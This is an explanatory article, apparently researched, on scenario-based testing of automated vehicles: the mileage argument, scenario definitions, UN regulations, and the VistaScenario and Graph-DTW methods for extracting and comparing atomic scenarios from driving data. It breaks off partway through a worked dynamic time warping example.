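# Scenario-based testing of automated vehicles: extracting atomic scenarios and corner cases from driving data

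## Why automated vehicles are tested by scenario

An automated vehicle uses a computer to do some or all of the driving, which includes sensing the road, deciding what to do, and steering, accelerating and braking. Scenario-based testing is one way to judge how safely it drives. Engineers put the vehicle, or more often its software running in a simulator, into short traffic situations called scenarios and check how it responds. For example, a car may pull out of a side road, or a pedestrian may step off the kerb behind a parked van.

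People can write scenarios from experience. The French transport ministry works with lists of them, and its method paper, *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (DGITM, 2024), makes scenarios central to its risk analysis. Recordings of real traffic, made by drones or by sensors on cars, contain many more scenarios. Nobody can watch all the recordings, so researchers write programs that pick out the parts worth testing. *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2020) describes the ultimate goal as a database of all the relevant scenarios that an automated vehicle has to cope with in the real world. Determining whether any database can come close to including them all is harder than extracting scenarios from recordings.

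### The mileage argument

The obvious alternative to testing by scenario is to let the vehicles drive and count the crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles automated vehicles would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse than human drivers. It compared them with the human record in the United States, where 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

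Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. The chance of getting through that mile without one is R = 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A fleet that was only just as dangerous as human drivers could still have a clean run by luck, and Rⁿ is the probability of that luck. For 95% confidence (C = 0.95) the run has to be long enough to push it down to 5%. Solving Rⁿ = 1 − C for n gives

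n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

This is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. Real fleets will have fatal crashes, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating their rate to within 20% at 95% confidence would require observing (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Safer vehicles would take even longer to test because their fatal crashes would be rarer.

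The argument is strongest for deaths, because injuries and crashes are more common and take fewer miles to test. Americans report 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so by the same formula about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough for injuries, and less than 2 million without a crash would be enough for crashes. The assumed fleet of a hundred cars also dates from 2016. Three thousand cars driving around the clock would cover 275 million miles in five months. But a fleet of that size is already a business carrying passengers, so the public would be exposed to the risk before safety was proven, and the proof would hold only if the software stayed the same throughout.

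One objection to the formula is that it assumes nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for system-safety specialists, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues calls this unrealistic, since nobody would develop such a vehicle without abundant precautions. On this view, it is better to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. Even then, strong claims remain hard to prove, and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. Scenario tests are one of the main sources of that initial confidence.

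Scenario-based tests save effort because most miles of driving are uneventful. If a dangerous lane change happened once in ten thousand miles, to take an invented figure, a simulator could skip the miles between and run the lane change thousands of times with small variations. But people choose which scenarios to include in a collection, so situations may not appear in it as often as they do on the road. Even if a car passes every test, one can infer little about deaths per mile without knowing how often each situation occurs and which ones the collection lacks.

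### Scenes, scenarios and four levels of detail

The usual definitions of scene and scenario come from Ulbrich and colleagues. A scene describes the road, the road users and the relations between them at one moment. A scenario is, in their words, "the temporal development between several scenes in a sequence of scenes".

De Gelder and colleagues found this too loose for software to use, so they defined a scenario as a quantitative description of everything relevant to an ego vehicle between the first relevant event and the last. The ego vehicle is the one whose point of view the scenario takes. It is often the vehicle under test, but in a recording it may be any car in the traffic. They concede that "relevant" is subjective. Two programs may therefore cut the same recording at different moments without either being wrong, so every extraction method needs its own rule for where a scenario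 starts and stops. One such rule cuts the recording whenever the ego vehicle begins to interact with different road users or in a different way, and the resulting pieces are called atomic scenarios.

The same paper distinguishes scenarios from scenario categories. "Cut-in", in which a car changes lane into the space just ahead of another, is a category. A single cut-in that a drone filmed on a particular morning is a scenario in that category.

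Scenarios also differ in how much they leave unspecified. Menzel and colleagues distinguished functional, logical and concrete scenarios, and Neurohr and colleagues later added an abstract level between functional and logical. Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026) use all four levels in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, and the abstract row below draws on their own cut-in example. The numbers in the last two rows are illustrative.

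| Level | Form | A cut-in on a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Ordinary language | A slower car in the right-hand lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane, close ahead of it |
| Abstract | Formal statements that a computer can check | The car is in the adjacent right lane, heading the same way; then it is in the ego lane, ahead and to the side; then it is directly ahead, within a distance d |
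| Logical | Parameters with ranges and, where known, probabilities | Ego speed 25 to 35 m/s; other car slower by 0 to 20 m/s; gap at lane entry 5 to 60 m |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Ego speed 30 m/s; other car 20 m/s; gap 15 m |

People use functional scenarios for discussion, while computers use abstract scenarios to search recordings. Connected Automated Driving's *Glossary*, a European list of terms, calls abstract scenarios formalised and declarative, meaning that they state what must be true but leave open how it came about. The two levels are not completely distinct. Even the abstract cut-in needs one number, the distance d, because without it any car that changed lane half a kilometre ahead would count as a cut-in.

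A simulator can run only concrete scenarios, and their number grows quickly. Dividing each of the three ranges in the table into twenty steps gives 8,000 tests, even without adding rain, a curve, a third car or the speed of the sideways movement. Most of those combinations may hardly ever occur. Recorded traffic is useful here too, because it shows which combinations drivers produce and how often.

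The operational design domain (ODD) limits these ranges. It is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to drive. A system designed for dry motorways does not need a scenario with a cyclist at a snowy crossroads, but it does need one in which snow begins to fall while it is driving. Work in this field began earlier for motorways because their ODD is comparatively simple. The framework for scenario-based safety evaluation in the BSI standard *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* applies only to limited-access highways.

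### When a cut-in counts as passed

A test also needs a criterion. The measure most commonly used in these criteria is time-to-collision (TTC), the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For one car behind another, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the concrete cut-in above, the gap is 15 metres and the ego vehicle is 10 m/s faster, so TTC is 1.5 seconds.

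UN Regulation No. 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems, turns TTC into a pass condition for this manoeuvre. The system must avoid a collision if, at the moment the other car intrudes into the lane,

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the speed difference between the two cars. The formula corresponds to a simple picture of braking. Suppose that 0.35 seconds pass before the brakes take hold, and that the ego vehicle then slows by 6 m/s every second while the other car holds its speed. During the delay the gap shrinks by 0.35 × v_rel. During the braking it shrinks by another v_rel² / (2 × 6), after which the two cars are travelling equally fast and the danger is over. The sum is the smallest gap that suffices, and dividing it by v_rel turns it into a TTC.

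At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the TTC threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The concrete cut-in has a TTC of 1.5 seconds, which is above the threshold, so a system that hits the other car has failed. If the gap had been 10 metres, TTC would have been 1.0 second, and under the formula the system would no longer be required to avoid the crash. Doubling the speed difference to 20 m/s more than triples the necessary gap, to about 40 metres.

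Measuring two speeds and a gap therefore turns a single recorded cut-in into a test with a definite answer. But time to collision (TTC) assumes that nobody brakes or swerves. It also misses tailgating, because a car following five metres behind another at exactly the same speed has an infinite TTC even though it is not safe. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that indexes documents on vehicle regulation, tested how well different warning measures distinguished crashes from normal driving. It used SHRP2, a collection of driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, TTC scored 0.832 and distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883. TTC is useful for filtering recordings, but it is a poor sole basis for choosing which moments to test.

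### Corner cases, edge cases and extreme scenarios

Researchers look for rare and difficult situations but do not agree on what to call them. In older engineering usage, an edge case has one parameter at its limit, such as a very high speed, and a corner case has several at their limits together, as at the corner of a box. Writers on automated driving often use both terms for anything unusual. Ramdhan and colleagues, for instance, contrast edge cases with common ones and give the example of a vehicle ahead braking harder than 5 m/s², which others would call an extreme scenario.

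An extreme scenario lies far from most others of its kind on a chosen measure, usually of risk. A computer can find it from the recordings and the measure, without any information about the system under test. A corner case is a rare or unexpected situation that a driving system may handle badly, so it depends on the system as well as on the traffic. Hard braking by the vehicle ahead may be extreme but easy to handle for an automated vehicle that brakes quickly. A school bus standing still with its stop sign out is often unremarkable by time to collision (TTC), but Ramdhan and colleagues mention that robotaxis passing such buses led to a federal investigation of Waymo, the American robotaxi company. Some corner cases arise only from what appears in the camera images, not from how anyone moves. "Edge case" is best read as a loose synonym for either term, depending on the writer.

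### What regulators ask for

The cut-in formula is a traditional kind of regulation, with a fixed manoeuvre and a fixed threshold. The newest international rules take a different approach. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). There are two regulations because UN vehicle rules rest on two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each signatory is then expected to begin adopting all or part of such a regulation into its own law, or to give notice of why it cannot.

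Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote.

Both texts require evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the other main duties in the Global Technical Regulation: a company safety management system, monitoring after the vehicles are on sale, and a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system can do the whole driving task safely. UN News adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that the manufacturer must show that its test environments, including simulators,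 are credible. Presenting the rules in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", in the words of the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A manufacturer therefore has to choose many of its own scenarios and justify the choice. How strong that justification must be is still under discussion. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on testing the fallback response, which is what the system does when it cannot carry on driving normally. The guidance encourages manufacturers to explain their choice and number of scenarios. The proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), also removed an earlier reference to statistical methods for judging sample size. Under this wording,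 an assessor would judge the manufacturer's argument that it has tested enough scenarios.

The assessor could also use scenarios other than the company's. Another piece of proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says that the assessor should base its own confirmatory tests on the feature, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. These tests may lie inside the ODD, at its boundary or beyond it. A further proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would let the approval authority name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more. To use that power well, an authority needs independent knowledge of what happens in traffic, which large collections of extracted scenarios could provide. A British paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identified requirements in Regulation 185 that lack specific assessment provisions, and a European Commission paper that October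 still listed generating evidence for the safety case as needing further work.

Other rule-makers prescribe more. According to its text, the European Union's law on fully automated vehicles relies heavily on the traffic scenarios relevant to each use of the vehicle, and it sets the parameters that manufacturers and authorities are to use for them. China helped draft the UN rules. Its national standard adds uniform test scenarios to the UN's mixture of simulation, track and road tests, according to TMTPost's *中国牵头制定的联合国自动驾驶系统全球技术法规获批发布*, a Chinese report on the June vote. That standard, GB 44721:2026, came out on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

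Uniform scenarios make two vehicles easy to compare, but they give manufacturers an incentive to tune their systems to the list. Scenarios chosen by the manufacturer can fit the system and its ODD much better, but somebody has to check that they were not chosen to favor the system. In either case, a simulated test is only as reliable as the simulator. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November 2026 that a separate standard on this subject, ISO/PAS 34506, had been published.

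### The recordings

Most extraction methods start from tracks, which record the position, speed and heading of each road user over time. Researchers obtain tracks from above or from inside the traffic, and the viewpoint affects what they can find.

A drone hovering over a road records every vehicle at once, with little hidden from view, and drivers are unlikely to notice it and change their behaviour. However, it covers only one stretch of road and flies only in decent weather. Two public drone datasets recur in the research. highD contains recordings of German motorways, so it is a natural source of cut-ins, lane changes and car-following. INTERACTION covers busier places in several countries, such as junctions, roundabouts and merging lanes, which were chosen because drivers there have to negotiate with one another.

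A vehicle log is a recording from a car's own sensors as the car drives through many streets. It can include camera images, so it may show a stop sign or wet asphalt that a set of tracks would leave out, but a lorry alongside can hide half the scene. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset consists of short logs from Waymo's vehicles in American cities, with tracks of surrounding road users and lane maps. Argoverse 2, from the former self-driving company Argo AI, includes 15-second logs with camera images, tracks and detailed maps. Ramdhan and colleagues searched 850 of these logs, which amount to about three and a half hours of driving, or less than 90 miles at the 25 miles per hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed.

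## Cutting a drive into atomic scenarios by interaction type: MetaScenario and VistaScenario

A drone may film a car for half a minute as it follows a lorry, lets another car in and takes an exit, but nothing in the recorded track shows where one situation ends and the next begins. A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, led by Cheng Chang and Li Li, proposed placing a boundary wherever the ego vehicle's interactions change.

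The group introduced the atomic scenario, under the name "atom scenario", in *MetaScenario* (2022). According to the paper, public driving datasets record different things in different formats, and have too few annotations for researchers to search them properly. *MetaScenario* addresses this with a common relational database, a set of linked tables that a researcher can query for, say, every recorded lane change. The project's code page, THU-changc17's *MetaScenario*, covers highD, INTERACTION, Argoverse and NGSIM, an older American collection of vehicle tracks. For each fragment, the software records the start and end times, the driving behaviour and the interactions with neighbouring road users.

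Users of that software have to set the distance around the ego vehicle and the length of time it analyzes. *Interaction-Based Driving Scenario Classification and Labeling* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes these settings as relatively fixed in the original work. A hypothetical fixed window of five seconds would split a nine-second merge in two and add three seconds of ordinary driving to a two-second swerve. The 2024 paper's framework, VistaScenario, instead bases the length of each piece on the interactions.

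### What an atomic scenario contains

VistaScenario defines a scenario by five parts, all tied to the same stretch of time: the ego vehicle, the series of scenes, the driving tasks the ego vehicle has to complete, its behaviour, and its interactions with other road users and the road. Each scene has four parts: the ego vehicle, the surrounding elements that interact with it at that moment, the relations between all of these, and their states, such as speed. This is narrower than the usual meaning of a scene because it leaves out every vehicle that is nearby but not interacting with the ego vehicle.

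The program stores each scene as a semantic graph. The nodes represent vehicles and points on the lane map, along with their attributes and states, and the edges represent the relations between them. When a car cuts in front of the ego vehicle, the edge between them might be labeled "front left" in one frame and "front" a few seconds later. An atomic scenario is a series of these graphs, one per frame.

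The published algorithm cuts a drive into atomic scenarios by comparing only the set of interacting vehicles and their interaction types from one frame to the next. Tasks and behaviour are part of a scenario's description but do not affect where it is cut. An ego vehicle that follows the same car from motorway speed to a standstill therefore stays in one atomic scenario, however hard it brakes.

### The five interaction types

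VistaScenario sorts interactions by how the vehicles' paths conflict and by what determines where they conflict. Drivers' choices create a dynamic interaction area, which moves with the vehicles and disappears when the interaction ends. A static interaction area stays in one place, usually because the road layout forces vehicles together, as at a ramp or a junction.

| Interaction type | How the paths conflict | Traffic example |
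|---|---|---|
| Dynamic following line | One vehicle drives behind another in the same direction | A car keeps its distance from a lorry on a motorway |
| Dynamic heading line | Two vehicles approach each other head-on | A car comes the wrong way down a street, or the lane markings are unclear |
| Dynamic conflict line | One vehicle moves into space that another has the right to use | A car changes lane just ahead of the ego vehicle |
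| Static conflict line | The road layout brings vehicles from different lanes into one lane | A car joins a motorway from a slip road |
| Static conflict point | Paths cross at a place fixed by the road layout | A car turning left at a junction crosses the path of a car going straight on |

A motorway cut-in and a merge from a slip road can look almost identical, but they get different labels because the drivers face different decisions. A driver changing lanes by choice decides both when and where to do it, while a driver merging from a slip road mainly decides when, because the road layout determines where. At a crossing, drivers have to work out who goes first. The program needs an annotated lane map as well as the tracks to tell these cases apart.

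### From raw frames to segments in four layers

The slicing program works from the point of view of one ego vehicle at a time and passes every frame of the recording through four layers, which Chang and colleagues call a spatiotemporal tree.

1. **Search.** The program collects all vehicles and road nodes within a certain area around the ego vehicle. How large the area is depends on the kind of road. It also looks up the vehicles' states and goals for some time ahead.
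2. **Yes/no filter.** For each vehicle found, the program checks whether its path or goal overlaps or crosses the ego vehicle's future path. If so, it keeps the vehicle and gives it a provisional interaction type. It discards the rest.
3. **Time filter.** A vehicle may be going to change lane in ten seconds without having started yet. The program therefore picks a measurement suited to the interaction type, such as sideways speed for a lane change or steering angle for a turn, and checks it over a short window of time. If every value in the window meets a threshold, the interaction is under way. Otherwise the program sets the vehicle aside and checks it again in later frames.
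4. **Merge.** The program compares each frame with the one before. If the interacting vehicles and the interaction types are the same, it adds the frame to the current segment. If either has changed, it closes the segment and opens a new one.

In the paper's written description, the merge layer also requires that the zones where vehicles settle the right of way stay the same, a condition missing from the pseudocode. The program stops merging and starts a new segment when the number of interacting vehicles reaches a limit, for which the paper suggests ten, so dense traffic can produce cuts unrelated to any change in interactions.

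### An invented drive, cut into five

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane of a city road with two lanes in each direction. Car A is directly ahead of it, car B is in the lane to its left and slightly in front, and car D is coming the other way. After a few seconds, B moves into the gap behind A to prepare for a right turn at the next junction. As they reach the junction, car C pulls out of the side road and turns left across the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle slows to let C clear, then drives straight on. The table assumes that only the car directly ahead counts as followed.

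| Time | Interacting vehicles and types | Why the segment ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 s | A: dynamic following line | B starts to move sideways |
| 8–12 s | A: dynamic following line; B: dynamic conflict line | B settles in ahead of the ego vehicle, which now follows B instead of A |
| 12–18 s | B: dynamic following line | C starts its turn |
| 18–20 s | B: dynamic following line; C: static conflict point | B turns off to the right |
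| 20–23 s | C: static conflict point | C clears the ego vehicle's lane |

D appears in the search layer, but its path never meets the ego vehicle's, so the yes/no filter removes it. B passes that filter well before the eighth second, since the recording shows that it will end up in the ego vehicle's lane, but the time filter excludes B until its sideways speed rises. There would be a cut at the twelfth second even if A had driven off long before, because B's label changes from conflict line to following line.

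The cut at 20 seconds is harder to defend because it splits the ego vehicle's response to C, which lasts from 18 to 23 seconds, across two segments. B's departure makes little difference to that response. Chang and colleagues describe each segment as containing a complete decision process, but their merge rule does not guarantee this when a second vehicle arrives or leaves in the middle of a decision.

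### Results on highD and INTERACTION

The group ran the program on one section of highD and on ramps and junctions from INTERACTION. Most segments lasted less than 15 seconds, and a few lasted 20 to 25 seconds. Segments with more interacting vehicles tended to last longer. The highD motorway section had the fewest interactions per segment. Ramps and junctions had more, partly because those recordings include congestion and partly because a driver waiting to pass through a shared area interacts with everyone else about to pass through it.

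On a desktop machine with a ten-core processor, slicing took an average of 0.34 seconds per segment on the motorway, 0.59 on ramps and 0.82 at junctions. At the junction rate, 100,000 segments would take about 23 hours. Computing time is therefore no obstacle to processing large recordings, even though the program has to run again for each car treated as the ego vehicle.

On average, the filters removed over 70% of the surrounding vehicles as non-interacting, which makes the segments simpler to describe and compare. But the percentage depends on how widely the program searches. If three of the ten vehicles within some distance interact with the ego vehicle, the filters remove 70%. A wider search that adds ten more distant vehicles, none of them relevant, would raise the figure to 85% without improving the filters. A high percentage also doesn't show whether the program removed the right vehicles.

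### Hindsight and thresholds

The yes/no filter uses each vehicle's future path, which is available in a recording but not while a car is driving. For use on the road, the group later replaced the recorded paths with predicted ones, so any interaction label then depends on the prediction. Using future paths seems harmless when building a test collection, since the recording is complete before it is cut into scenarios.

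The filter can still miss interactions that drivers resolved early, although such near misses would make good tests. For example, a driver may drift towards the ego vehicle's lane, notice the ego vehicle and pull back. The recorded path never enters that lane, so a filter that looks for overlapping paths would discard the car even though its driver reacted to the ego vehicle. The filter also considers drivers' goals, but tracks don't record these, and the best evidence for a goal is usually where the car went.

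The time filter's thresholds determine when an interaction starts. Suppose a car's sideways speed rises steadily from zero to 1 m/s over two seconds. With a threshold of 0.1 m/s, the lane change begins after 0.2 seconds, and with 0.5 m/s, after one second. If the ego vehicle is closing at 10 m/s, the 0.8-second difference shortens the gap at the start of the scenario by 8 metres, more than half the 15-metre gap in the earlier cut-in example. Chang and colleagues recommend smoothing the data and setting the thresholds low, so that the segment contains the whole manoeuvre. With low thresholds, however, ordinary wandering within a lane can count as the start of a lane change.

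This weakness is common to the field. *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data* (Roßberg, Hasirlioglu et al., 2026) describes rule-based extraction as simple and easy to interpret but sometimes sensitive to thresholds. It also points out that scenarios from methods with different definitions cannot be properly compared.

The VistaScenario experiments don't compare the program's cuts with human labels, which would be the natural check. Several people could mark where they think each interaction in a sample of recordings begins and ends, and the paper could then report how often the program's cuts match their marks. Instead, it reports the number, length and processing time of the segments, then uses them to search for risky cases and to train a program that predicts vehicle movements. Some risky cases were checked by hand, but that tests the search, not the cuts.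 The rival risk measures in the experiments were all applied to segments that VistaScenario had already cut, so agreement among them cannot show that the cuts were in sensible places.

### Whether five types are enough

Chang and colleagues make a strong claim for their list: "All complex interactions can be represented as the combinations of above types." A decent geometric argument supports something close to this. If two moving vehicles compete for the same piece of road, they are travelling along it in the same direction or in opposite directions, or their paths join or cross. The five types include all these possibilities. A busy junction can then be described as a list of pairs, with the ego vehicle following one car, crossing the path of another and merging with a third.

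Some cases don't fit neatly into the list. A driver who makes a U-turn in the middle of a street crosses the oncoming lane at a point that isn't set by a junction, but the list has only a static conflict point, not a dynamic one. One could stretch the dynamic conflict line to include the U-turn, since the driver is taking road space that others have the right to use, but two researchers might well label it differently.

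The more serious gaps are cases where something affects the ego vehicle without their paths meeting. A school bus on the other side of an undivided American road with its stop sign out requires the ego vehicle to stop, but the yes/no filter would remove the bus because their paths never meet. An ambulance approaching with its siren on may change how everyone drives long before it needs anyone's lane. A parked van matters because of what it hides from view. None of these cases is unusual, but the five types cannot express them, even in combination, because each type begins with two paths in conflict.

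The types also describe only vehicles. Pedestrians do not keep to lanes and have no steering angle for the time filter to measure, even if their route across the road could be called a conflict point. If a pedestrian steps out from behind the van and the ego vehicle brakes hard, nothing in the published algorithm triggers a cut, so the emergency ends up inside a segment labelled as following the car ahead. This omission hardly matters on a motorway, but in a city it leaves out many of the situations that a robotaxi most needs to handle. Chang and colleagues list mixed types of road users as future work.

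Even a correct label gives little information about a scenario's difficulty. A careful lane change 60 metres ahead and a reckless one 5 metres ahead are both labelled dynamic conflict lines. To distinguish them, VistaScenario uses a separate distance measure, Graph-DTW, which compares segments of the same type.

### Other places to make the cut

In *InterHub*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) at Tongji University in Shanghai set the boundaries of an interaction differently. They project each vehicle five seconds ahead at its current speed and count a conflict when two vehicles from different lanes would pass less than three seconds apart through the point where their paths meet. Vehicles linked by a chain of conflicts form one group, even if some have no direct conflict. The program then calculates the least total braking and acceleration that would resolve all the group's conflicts. An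 interaction lasts as long as that total stays above a threshold, ignoring short gaps.

One of their examples, from the Waymo data, has four cars at a junction. At first, two cars meet while a third follows one of them, and the effort needed to resolve the conflict is only about 0.1 m/s². It rises to around 2 m/s² when the fourth car arrives. The cars then leave one by one as they pass their conflict points. Jiang and colleagues treat all of this as a single event. The Tsinghua rule would tend to cut it each time one of the ego vehicle's partners came or went, as it did when car B turned off in the invented drive. Jiang and colleagues argue more generally that interactions among several vehicles are hard to break down into pairs.

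InterHub and VistaScenario cut similar recordings into very different segments. InterHub's 65,399 events, drawn from four datasets, last 1.13 seconds on average. The average for INTERACTION alone is 0.88 seconds, partly because, as Jiang and colleagues note, they received that dataset in four-second fragments. VistaScenario's segments often run for many seconds because they include ordinary car-following and whole manoeuvres. InterHub leaves out car-following and counts only the moments when somebody has to make an effort, so a car closing fast on the one ahead does not count as an interaction, however dangerous it is. That is a considerable omission for testing automated vehicles, and the Tsinghua list is the better guide here. When several cars negotiate at once, InterHub's events look closer to what a person would call one situation.

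Roßberg and colleagues start a new scenario when the ego vehicle's own behaviour changes, for example when it begins to brake or change lane. A car that follows another round a bend while others overtake is still in the same scenario, but a cut-in starts a new one if it makes the ego vehicle slow down. Ideally they would use the behaviour a correct system should show, but recordings do not contain this, so they use the recorded driver's behaviour. Their method therefore misses a cut-in if the driver is looking at a phone and fails to react, whereas VistaScenario would still register the other car's move. However, Roßberg and colleagues evaluated their change detection against ground-truth data, and VistaScenario's cuts still need a similar check.

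*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026) presents EVITA, a testing tool that classifies interactions by how one vehicle's change of course alters another's, without using path conflicts. It places nine possible changes on a grid, with "no change" in the middle and larger effects further out. The number of filled cells shows how many kinds of interaction a test has produced. In principle, this classification could register the school bus, because the ego vehicle stops for it. But it requires knowing what the vehicle would have done otherwise. Testers can find this out in a simulator by rerunning the vehicle's planning software, but not from a recording of human drivers.

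*Driving-RAG* (Chang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applied the Tsinghua group's scheme to path planning, using atomic scenarios as a reference library for a language model, GPT-4o-mini, that planned the ego vehicle's path. The program identified the interaction type of the current situation, searched only scenarios of that type, and added the most similar ones to the model's instructions. At the INTERACTION junction, the planned paths led to a collision in 4.8% of cases without examples, 4.8% with randomly chosen examples and 2.6% with similar ones. On a motorway section of CitySim, another drone dataset, the figures were 4.9%, 4.0% and 1.9%. The tests used hundreds of scenarios, so these differences may amount to only a handful of collisions. The results suggest that well-chosen atomic scenarios contain useful information about how people drive, but all the examples came from the same library,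 so the experiment did not test whether cutting by interaction type works better than other methods of cutting.

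## Searching atomic scenarios for extreme cases: the Graph-DTW distance

VistaScenario uses the Graph-DTW distance to find unusual atomic scenarios within an interaction type. The more two scenarios resemble each other, the smaller the distance between them. The program calculates this distance for every pair of scenarios, finds groups that lie close together, and treats the scenarios that belong to no group as extreme. Whether these are also dangerous depends on the details of the calculation.

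### Turning a scene into a tree

Graph-DTW rearranges the graph of each scene into a tree with the ego vehicle at the root. The second level contains the vehicles that interact with the ego vehicle, and each of these has the vehicles that interact with it on the level below. If the ego vehicle follows car A while A closes on a lorry, A is on the second level and the lorry is on the third, under A. Another tree alternates between vehicles and map points, so the comparison also includes the road layout.

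Chang and colleagues adapted these "computation trees" from *Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022), a general method for comparing graphs. Their experiments use trees with three levels, which stay small because most scenes have only one to four interacting vehicles.

### Three numbers for risk

Each vehicle in the tree carries the numbers that the program compares. For driving risk, Chang and colleagues use

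f = ( v/Δr, (v − v_ego)/Δr, (v² − v_ego²)/Δr ),

where v is the vehicle's speed, v_ego is the ego vehicle's speed and Δr is the distance between them. If the two vehicles are on crossing or merging paths, the program places a virtual car ahead of the ego vehicle on its own path and measures Δr to that.

When the other vehicle is directly ahead, each part resembles a familiar quantity. The speed part, v/Δr, is large when a fast vehicle is close, so it can reveal tailgating even if both cars are travelling at the same speed. The closing part, (v − v_ego)/Δr, equals −1/TTC when the ego vehicle is catching up. The squared part is twice the acceleration that would bring the ego vehicle to the other's speed within the distance Δr, and is negative for braking.

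Suppose the other car is 20 metres ahead at 20 m/s and the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s. The speed part is 20/20 = 1, the closing part is −5/20 = −0.25, and the squared part is (400 − 625)/20 = −11.25. Without scaling, the vector of these three numbers has a length of about 11.3, and the squared part accounts for over 99% of the squared length.

This can put scenarios in the wrong order. The example is fairly mild because TTC is four seconds, and steady braking at about 0.6 m/s² would prevent a collision if the other car held its speed. If the ego vehicle instead follows 5 metres behind a car and both travel at 25 m/s, the vector is (5, 0, 0), which is less than half as long as the one in the example, even though the driver has almost no room to react.

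The balance even depends on the unit of length. The speed and closing parts are the same in metres and kilometres because the lengths cancel out, but in kilometres the squared part shrinks to −0.01125 and the speed part dominates. Dividing each part by its typical spread in the data would solve this, but the published description includes no such step. There is also no agreed set of weights. In *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, a German study of similar distances, Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) see no obvious reason to weight positions, speeds and accelerations equally or unequally, though they note that the weights change the result.

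### Matching the vehicles in two scenes

Two scenes often contain different numbers of vehicles. Graph-DTW adds blank nodes to the smaller set to make the numbers equal, then looks for the pairing of nodes that gives the smallest distance between the scenes. This is a case of optimal transport, the problem of moving goods to a set of destinations at the lowest total cost.

For simplicity, suppose each vehicle has a single risk number. One scene has two cars, with risks of 2 and 5, and the other has one car, with a risk of 4. The program adds a blank node with a risk of 0 to the second scene. Pairing 2 with 4 and 5 with the blank gives a total difference of 2 + 5 = 7. Pairing 5 with 4 and 2 with the blank gives 1 + 2 = 3, so the program uses the second pairing. It then divides 3 by the number of pairs, 2, to get a distance of 1.5.

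In the full calculation, the cost of pairing two vehicles also includes the vehicles below them in the tree:

D(a, b) = ‖f_a − f_b‖ + w × (matching distance between the vehicles below a and those below b).

The weight w sets how much the lower level counts. The program works from the bottom of the tree to the top, then takes a weighted sum of the results for the vehicle tree and the road tree.

Dividing by the number of pairs makes a dangerous car stand out much less when both scenes also contain similar harmless cars. Suppose two scenes each contain one car, with risks of 10 and 1, so that the distance is 9. Adding the same three harmless cars to both scenes reduces the distance to 9/4 = 2.25, although the dangerous car is as dangerous as before. Blank nodes can also be confused with real ones. *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes the general method,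 which gives a blank node a value that no real node can have. If Graph-DTW fills its blanks with zeros, as its notation suggests, a stopped car next to a stopped ego vehicle looks the same as no car, though this does little harm when nothing is moving.

### Matching scenarios of different lengths

The program can now compare any frame of one scenario with any frame of another. But one lane change may take three seconds and another six, so comparing them frame by frame would match the end of the shorter one with the middle of the longer one. Dynamic time warping (DTW) avoids this by letting one frame match several consecutive frames of the other scenario.

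Suppose scenario A has three frames and scenario B has two, with these distances between them:

| | B, frame 1 | B, frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, frame 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A, frame 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A, frame 3 | 5 | 1 |

The program looks for the cheapest path from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each step goes down, right or diagonally down and right, so the path never skips a frame or goes back in time. The lowest cost of reaching a cell is the cell's own distance plus the lowest cost among the cells from which a step can reach it:

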